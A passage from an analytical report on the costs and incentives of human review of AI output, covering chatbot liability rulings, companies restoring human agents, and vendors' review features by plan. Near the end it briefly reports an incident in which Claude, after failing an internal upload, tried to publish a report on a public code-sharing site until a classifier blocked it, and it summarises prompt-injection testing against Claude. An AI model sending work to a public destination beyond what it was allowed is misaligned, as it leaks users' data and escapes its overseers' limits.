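| Ban on AI contributions | Maintainers, for the changes that remain | Honest contributors who would have used AI |
| Disclosure | Maintainers | Contributors, slightly |
| A person must understand the change | The contributor first, then maintainers | Newcomers who rely on AI to take part |
| Senior engineer signs off | Senior engineers | Junior engineers who wait for approval |
| Software approves low-risk changes | An AI reviewer that the company pays for | Whoever repairs or suffers from the errors it misses |

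Senior sign-off, the rule that Amazon denies having introduced, would take up much of senior engineers' time. If a senior engineer reviewed the work of five junior colleagues and spent 15 minutes on each pull request, the reviews would take about 27 hours a month at the early 2025 rate of pull requests in He and colleagues' study. At the April 2026 rate, they would take 55 hours, roughly a third of the engineer's working time. The engineer would probably start to review faster and sign off on code with less scrutiny.

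The developers in the study each used about $856 of Claude Code in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. At $120 an hour, $19 buys less than ten minutes of a human reviewer's time, so a careful human review can cost more than the AI's work on the change. This gives managers a financial reason to automate the review too.

The saving is real only if the AI reviewer misses few serious errors, which a company can check fairly cheaply. Each year, it could pick 300 automatically approved changes at random and have an experienced engineer spend half an hour on each, which would take 150 hours and cost $18,000. It could also plant some known faults among the changes before the AI reviews them, to measure how many the AI catches and whether the engineers do better.

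## Chatbot liability rulings and the return of human agents

Most customer-service chatbots answer the public directly, so a false answer about a refund reaches the customer before anyone at the company has read it. Courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for such answers, and a few well-known companies have brought back human agents. The companies that brought agents back mostly did so for reasons other than liability, although people often cite their decisions alongside the rulings as proof that liability is restoring human review.

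### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The most cited ruling is the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

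Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, but later accounts, including *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), often attribute it to the airline.

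Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and gave false information without taking reasonable care, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The link to the correct policy was no defence, because Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

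The case is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided it on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada didn't file the contract terms it relied on. The case may not involve an AI hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* treats the false policy as something the AI made up, but the airline never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have repeated a badly written script. If so, an employee could have found the mistake by reading the script once.

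### The German rulings

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, is run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association objected, and the company immediately switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and a filter that removed the German word for "specialist" from the replies. But it wouldn't sign a binding promise not to repeat the claim, so the association sued.

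The company argued that the chatbot acted autonomously, that its training material was accurate and that consumers know they should check what an AI tells them. The court rejected these arguments. It reasoned that the company controlled the chatbot, since it had fixed the problem easily, and should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It also thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter.

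DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for the output of their website chatbots. If so, a record of careful review gives a company little legal protection. Such a record could help more under *Moffatt*, which was decided on negligence. Air Canada might have had a defence in that case if it had shown that it tested the chatbot properly.

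The Hamm ruling comes from a fairly senior court, but it was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Two related publishing companies had complained that a summary associated them with scams and subscription traps. The summary had mixed them up with unrelated businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, so Google couldn't use the legal protection search engines have for other people's content.

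Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The ruling was an interim order from a court of first instance. Google said it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

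The Munich court thought Google could have checked the summary by comparing it with the linked pages. It left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't checked. A court in Aachen followed the ruling in September and extended it to Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers. The AI had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had turned down two requests to correct it (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The judges wrote that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have been an automated review prompted by a complaint.

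Human review of every summary would be impossible at Google's scale. Schneier and Sanders cite more than five trillion searches a year, or about 160,000 a second. If only one search in 100 produced a summary and a reviewer needed 15 seconds for each, Google would need about 24,000 people reviewing at all times.

SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the Munich ruling with a Berlin court's June decision in a trademark case, which was more favourable to Google. Google's AI Overviews had named a company's perfumes and pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court found that Google had not used the trademarks itself, partly because each statement reflected a search result and linked to it. The rulings don't necessarily conflict, because trademark claims and false-statement claims involve different legal tests. Together they give companies a reason to keep AI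 answers close to their sources and to show the links.

### How far American law has gone

DLA Piper knew of no American ruling on a comparable case by 15 June 2026. In July, a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The suit can continue, but no court has found Google liable. Google also made the AI itself, which puts it in a different position from a shop or airline that buys a chatbot from a vendor.

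In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether others share the blame. Test results and conversation logs may therefore be more useful to a company in California than they were to Aesthetify.

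Schneier and Sanders want companies to be liable because that would push them to make their AI more accurate. They accept that some uses of AI would then stop being profitable. In their view, liability would lead to better chatbots or fewer of them, and neither outcome requires a person to check the answers.

### What a wrong answer costs

Avoiding awards the size of Moffatt's C$812 would not justify much spending on human review. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a year, each with one important answer. If 1% of those answers are false, and one in 100 customers who receive a false answer wins C$812, the company would pay 100 awards a year. The total would be C$81,200, or about eight cents per conversation.

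At an assumed staff cost of C$30 an hour, spending 30 seconds reading an answer costs C$0.25. Handling a whole conversation takes eight minutes and costs C$4, compared with C$0.50 for the chatbot. The last row of the table is based on the company spending C$20,000 a year to write and maintain standard answers on refunds and prices, which are assumed to prevent half of the awards. Every figure except the size of the award is an assumption.

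| Response | Extra cost per year | Most it could save in awards |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads each answer before the customer sees it | C$250,000 | C$81,200 |
| People handle every conversation | C$3.5 million | C$81,200 |
| Standard answers on refunds and prices | C$20,000 | C$40,600 |

Even a perfect reviewer would save the company less than a third of what the review cost. But if each claim also cost C$2,000 in legal expenses, the 100 claims would cost C$281,200. Reading every answer would then pay for itself if the reviewer caught at least 89% of the errors that led to claims, though standard answers would still be a much better investment.

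Paying the customer is cheaper still. If Air Canada had refunded the C$650.88 when its employee admitted the mistake, it would have saved C$161.14, as well as the work of defending the case and years of bad publicity. A company can let its chatbot make mistakes and compensate the people who complain, as long as the mistakes are cheap and most customers don't pursue them.

The German orders create a larger risk, because one association can sue on behalf of consumers generally and each repeated violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. But each order covers particular statements. The company has a strong reason to stop its chatbot from repeating them, and a filter does this more reliably than an employee who reads thousands of replies. Companies can also buy insurance against chatbot errors.

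Bad publicity from a chatbot's error may cost a company more than a damages award, because customers who cancel reduce revenue even if they never sue. In April 2025, the support bot at Cursor, a coding-tool company, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, but the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before co-founder Michael Truell corrected it, according to PYMNTS.

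### Why Klarna and Commonwealth Bank kept people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote agents with flexible hours so that customers could always reach a person.

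Klarna kept its AI assistant when it brought in new human agents. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million. The new agents gave customers an alternative to the chatbot but were not there to check its answers. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave service quality as the reason for adding them, which matters to a company whose customers can easily pay another way.

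Pressure to keep human agents came from staff at Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were actually rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and offered the workers the chance to keep them.

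The bank's legal risk came from employment law. An Australian employer can generally make someone redundant only if it no longer needs anyone to do the job. The dispute was about how many calls the bank received, and nobody had to show that the voice bot had given a customer false information.

| Company | Main pressure | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Service quality | Recruited human agents and kept the AI assistant |
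| Commonwealth Bank | Labour dispute | Reversed 45 job cuts |
| Cursor | Angry customers | Corrected the false policy in public |
| Aesthetify | Legal claim over false answers | Added an instruction and a word filter |

Of the four companies, only Aesthetify acted under a legal threat over a false answer, and it didn't add a person. Four cases can't establish a pattern, and companies may avoid mentioning legal risk when explaining decisions to the press. A company that quietly settled a claim and then hired more agents would not appear in the table. Still, neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank is good evidence that liability creates demand for human review.

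### What companies do instead of adding reviewers

Narrowing what a chatbot may discuss is often the simplest repair. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off the AI part of its British chatbot after a customer got it to swear and criticise the company. Aesthetify's filter blocked only one subject and let the chatbot continue with the rest. A filter works only for problems the company has anticipated or heard about, so Aesthetify's would not stop a false answer about the risks of a treatment.

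Fixed answers suit questions about prices, refunds and deadlines, where the company knows the right answer and many customers ask the same thing. Reviewing them is also much cheaper than paying someone to read every conversation. If a lawyer who charges C$300 an hour spends two hours on a refund answer that 50,000 customers read in a year, the review costs about one cent per customer. But someone has to update the answer whenever the policy changes, or the chatbot will give the outdated answer to everyone who asks.

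An escalation button lets a customer ask for a person. It works well when the customer can tell that something has gone wrong, such as when the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the question. But a customer who receives a plausible false answer has no reason to press the button.

Disclaimers cost almost nothing to add, but the rulings suggest that they don't protect companies much. The Hamm court rejected the argument that consumers already know AI makes mistakes. The Munich judges noted that Google's summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning beside the answer might help a little. However, telling customers to verify everything a chatbot writes gives them a reason not to use it.

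Since the German rulings, lawyers have mostly advised companies on systems for overseeing chatbots. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reproduces a recommendation to combine topic filters, guardrails, escalation to human review, monitoring and spot checks. Pfitzer advises companies to have a working process for investigating complaints and removing false statements. Several of these measures involve a person, but usually after the customer has read the answer. This approach resembles the systemic oversight that the EU AI Act encourages. Companies that follow the advice will want searchable conversation logs and tools for testing a chatbot before launch, but will have little use for a screen where staff approve each answer before it is sent.

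### Laws that give customers a person

Legislators have begun to require human agents directly. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). European Union rules that took effect in June 2026 let consumers of financial services sold at a distance ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. They can ask before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader law that lets customers of large companies and essential services, such as energy and telecommunications, ask to speak to a person. Companies have a year to adapt.

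These laws may increase the employment of human agents more than the court rulings do. If 10% of the customers in the earlier example asked for a person, and each conversation took eight minutes, the company would need about 13,300 hours of work a year. At C$30 an hour, this would cost about C$400,000, roughly five times the assumed awards. Making the chatbot more accurate would reduce this expense only if better answers led fewer customers to ask for a person.

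A business that only has to try to reach an agent, or that may call back later, can also save money by keeping a small team and letting customers wait. It could also hire agents who have no authority to change anything and who read from the same incorrect policy as the chatbot. A law that sets a time limit for connecting customers to an agent is easy to enforce with phone records, but those records don't show whether the agent solved the problem.

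Access to a human agent also differs from human review, because the agent deals only with what the customer asks. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day the chatbot gave the false advice, and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about applying after the trip. Moffatt had little reason to ask about this, because the chatbot had already answered the question.

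## People and firms outside enterprise contracts

Most of the pressure for review features comes from organisations with lawyers, security staff and large contracts. But a small clinic, a solo lawyer or a tenant fighting an eviction may also rely on AI for tasks where a mistake would be serious. Enterprise demand helps them only if vendors include the same features in cheaper plans.

### Review features by plan

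Anthropic sells its Claude apps to individuals, small teams and large organisations. All paid plans include Cowork, an agent for office work. The table combines Anthropic's list of plan features with prices and minimums from its *What is the Team plan?* and *What is the Enterprise plan?* and from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors.

| | Pro (one person) | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
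| Monthly price per person | $20 | $20–25, or $100–125 with more usage | From $20, plus all usage |
| Smallest purchase | One person | Two people | 20 seats |
| Audit log and compliance interface | No | No | Yes |
| Customer controls how long Anthropic keeps data | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic trains models on conversations | Unless the user opts out | Not by default | Not by default |
| How new Cowork tasks start | Moving to automatic approval | Moving to automatic approval | Mostly with manual approval |

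With annual billing, an Enterprise seat can cost the same as a standard Team seat. But the Team price includes a usage allowance, while Enterprise customers pay for all usage separately and must buy at least 20 seats. A clinic with five staff would pay $4,800 a year for Enterprise before anyone used Claude, compared with $1,200 for five Team seats. Among these plans, only Enterprise offers the HIPAA configuration and the contract that American health privacy law requires before a vendor handles patient data. The clinic would have to pay for 15 extra seats or buy a specialist medical product.

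Team customers can send a stream of Cowork events, including people's approval decisions, to their own monitoring software, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. A small firm would need that software and someone to look at the events. Anthropic warns that the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

The defaults are also more cautious on the Enterprise plan. Cowork can run on Anthropic's servers, which lets it continue after the user closes their laptop. This setting is on by default for Team and off for Enterprise. Most new Enterprise tasks in Cowork still start with manual approval, though those in its Chrome side panel already start with automatic approval. Employees can change the approval mode during a session unless an administrator has removed the automatic option.

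Individuals can also choose manual approval, using the menu described in Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. Their plans don't include the audit log, or an administrator to stop them from turning off manual approval when they are in a hurry.

OpenAI divides ChatGPT's features by plan in a similar way. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed no compliance logs or role-based controls on the free plan, and free users had to opt out to keep OpenAI from training models on their content. The Business plan, for two or more users, excluded business data from training by default. Enterprise added role-based access and custom retention at a negotiated price.

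Both companies give small teams reasonable data terms but reserve the most complete records for their largest customers. Companies that need an audit trail for a regulator can usually afford a more expensive plan, so restricting the log to that plan is a convenient way to charge them more. This is probably a bigger reason than the cost of storing a small firm's logs. When Anthropic cut the Team price in January 2026 to attract growing teams, its *Updates to Claude Team* (2026) emphasised the lower price and larger usage allowance.

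### Unapproved accounts at work

Employees of a company with an enterprise plan may still use AI outside it. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. The firm asked the workers whether they had ever used AI for their job "WITHOUT explicit approval" from IT or security staff. Fifty-two percent had, and 24% did so regularly.

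The question covers a lot of harmless behaviour, such as trying a chatbot once before an employer had a policy. Every worker in the sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the share of all employees who would answer yes is probably lower. Okta sells tools for finding and controlling unapproved AI, which gives it a reason to prefer a broad question. The 24% figure for regular use of unapproved tools is more useful for judging how much work is missing from an employer's records, though the survey didn't measure the amount of work.

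The rates ranged from 67% in the United States to 31% in France. If workers were spread across countries in the same proportions as the whole sample, only about 49 were French, so the French figure could be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. The gap with the United States is still too large to be due to chance alone.

Okta also reports that 39% of the workers who used unapproved tools had shared confidential company documents with AI, and that more than 20% had shared login details. But the question covered sharing with any AI tool in the past six months, so some of these workers may have shared the documents only with a tool their employer had approved.

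Employees who use unapproved accounts bypass their employer's review features. For example, an analyst at a bank with Claude Enterprise might paste a loan application into a personal Pro account and copy the summary into the bank's own software. The bank's Claude log would have no entry for the session. The analyst's personal settings, not the bank's, would determine whether an agent asks before acting and whether Anthropic may train on the conversation. The bank may still have the analyst's sign-off on the loan, but that record would not show an auditor that AI was involved.

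Domain capture, an enterprise control, narrows this gap by letting a company take charge of accounts that staff open with their work email addresses. It doesn't cover accounts they open with personal addresses, and Okta found that 80% of those who used unapproved tools did so because using their own accounts was easier. A ban may not be enough either, since 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Only 6% said they didn't know they needed approval.

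Stricter review can therefore backfire. If u is the share of AI work that employees do in unapproved accounts, and nobody reviews that work, the catch rate for the whole company is

d × (1 − u)

In a hypothetical company, review catches 40% of errors in the approved tool and none in the 10% of work done outside it, so the company catches 36% of all errors. If a stricter process raised the catch rate in the tool to 50% but drove 30% of work into personal accounts, the company would catch 35%. Okta didn't ask whether permission prompts drove anyone away, but it found that 57% of people who used unapproved tools thought the approval process for tools was too slow or difficult. For its review features to work, a company has to make the approved tool pleasant enough that people use it.

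Executives may not notice when staff use AI tools outside the enterprise plan. Ninety percent of the executives Okta surveyed were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used. A manager who believes that everyone works inside the plan will overestimate how much of the organisation's AI use its logs record.

### High stakes and little buying power

Most of the lawyers in American cases about false AI citations work in small practices, though most law firms are small. A lawyer who works alone doesn't meet the Team plan's two-member minimum, and on the Pro plan has to remember to opt out of model training before entering a client's confidential information. The lack of an audit log probably matters less, because a log would mostly record what the lawyer already knows and nobody else at the practice would read it. A second reader and a full legal database would be much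 more useful.

People without a lawyer may not know that they need tools to check AI output. Liu and colleagues observe that court guides for people representing themselves don't mention AI, false citations or the penalties for filing them, and give a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example. Someone who has never heard that a chatbot can invent a case has no reason to look for a checking tool, even a free one.

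Checking citations is cheaper in Canada than in the United States, where many opinions are available only from paid services. CanLII, a free nonprofit database, covers every Canadian jurisdiction, so courts there can reasonably expect people without lawyers to confirm that a case exists. But CanLII doesn't allow AI agents to search it automatically, which also keeps out free tools that could check citations for people who don't know how.

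Liu and colleagues want AI companies to build citation checks into their free plans, or to switch users to a stronger model for high-stakes legal questions. A check that required a model to read a million tokens (the small units of text that models process) and write 50,000 would cost about $2.50 per filing at the list price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. An opposing lawyer who bills $300 an hour charges that much for 30 seconds of work. But the vendor would pay for the check, while the court and the other side would get the savings. Free users pay nothing either way, so the vendor has little commercial reason to offer the check unless bad publicity or a legal duty gives it one.

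Courts could pay for citation checks themselves, since they bear much of the burden of a false citation. Liu and colleagues suggest screening documents automatically at or before filing, which would give clerks more time to help people without lawyers. Stanford and Los Angeles County have introduced AI tools that check for defects in requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the other side hasn't responded. Screening every filing would protect people who never asked for a review feature, even without their vendors' cooperation.

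### Which features reached everyone

Some features built for businesses spread to cheaper plans. Anthropic introduced single sign-on, which lets staff log in through their employer's system, as part of its Enterprise plan, and Team customers now have it too. Anthropic announced audit logs at the same time but still restricts them to Enterprise organisations, according to its *Access audit logs*. Single sign-on helps an employer control who can use Claude but doesn't help anyone review what Claude produces, so its spread is weak evidence that human review features will follow.

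Auto mode in Claude Code is a better example of a safety feature reaching individuals, though it replaces human review. It started on the Team plan, where at first an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. By August it was the default for individual subscribers too.

Individuals also benefit from Anthropic's work on the classifier for professional use. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt. The classifier now also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, which could keep a freelancer without a security team from leaking a client's work.

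The benefit is harder to measure in other cases. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could trick Claude into harming the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode against three of Anthropic's newest models. But even with the permission checks off, the average success rate against its latest models was 0.09%, so most of the protection in that test came from the models, which individuals and enterprise customers share.

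Anthropic made automatic approval the default for individual and Team users of Claude Code while it was still optional for Enterprise customers, and it is following a similar order in its other apps. Individuals have less power to object, and Anthropic can learn from their reactions before it approaches customers with larger contracts. By the time an Enterprise administrator hears that the default will change, millions of other people may already be used to working without approval prompts.

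### Whose preferences bring in revenue

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from enterprise clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* from June 2026. Sacra's figures, taken from Anthropic's later stock-market filings, are consistent with this. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who paid by usage contributed $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and business and individual subscriptions contributed the other 21%.

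Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated among large customers. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, around $9 billion. The average large customer spent roughly $2.2 million and the average small one $230, so losing one large customer would cost Anthropic about as much as losing 9,600 small ones. Nobody negotiates for the small customers as a group, and Anthropic learns what they want mainly from what they click.

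Large customers don't necessarily use this power to ask for human review. Many build their own products on Claude and decide what their users can check. Others are more worried about cost. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and a technology executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". The Team plan now has spending controls but still lacks audit logs.

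Anthropic has a stronger direct financial reason to remove approval prompts for Enterprise customers than for Pro subscribers. On the usage-based Enterprise plan, it earns nothing while an agent waits for someone to approve an action, whereas on a fixed-price Pro subscription, a waiting agent saves it money. Yet the Cowork default for Enterprise customers is the last to change. The company evidently gives some weight to what their administrators want, at least until it decides they have had enough notice.

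Anthropic's revenue is weak evidence about the vendors most individuals use. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, MediaPost reports. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI has tested advertising on its cheaper plans, so OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic to care what individuals like. But advertising revenue depends on users' attention, and users who find a source check tedious can close the app.
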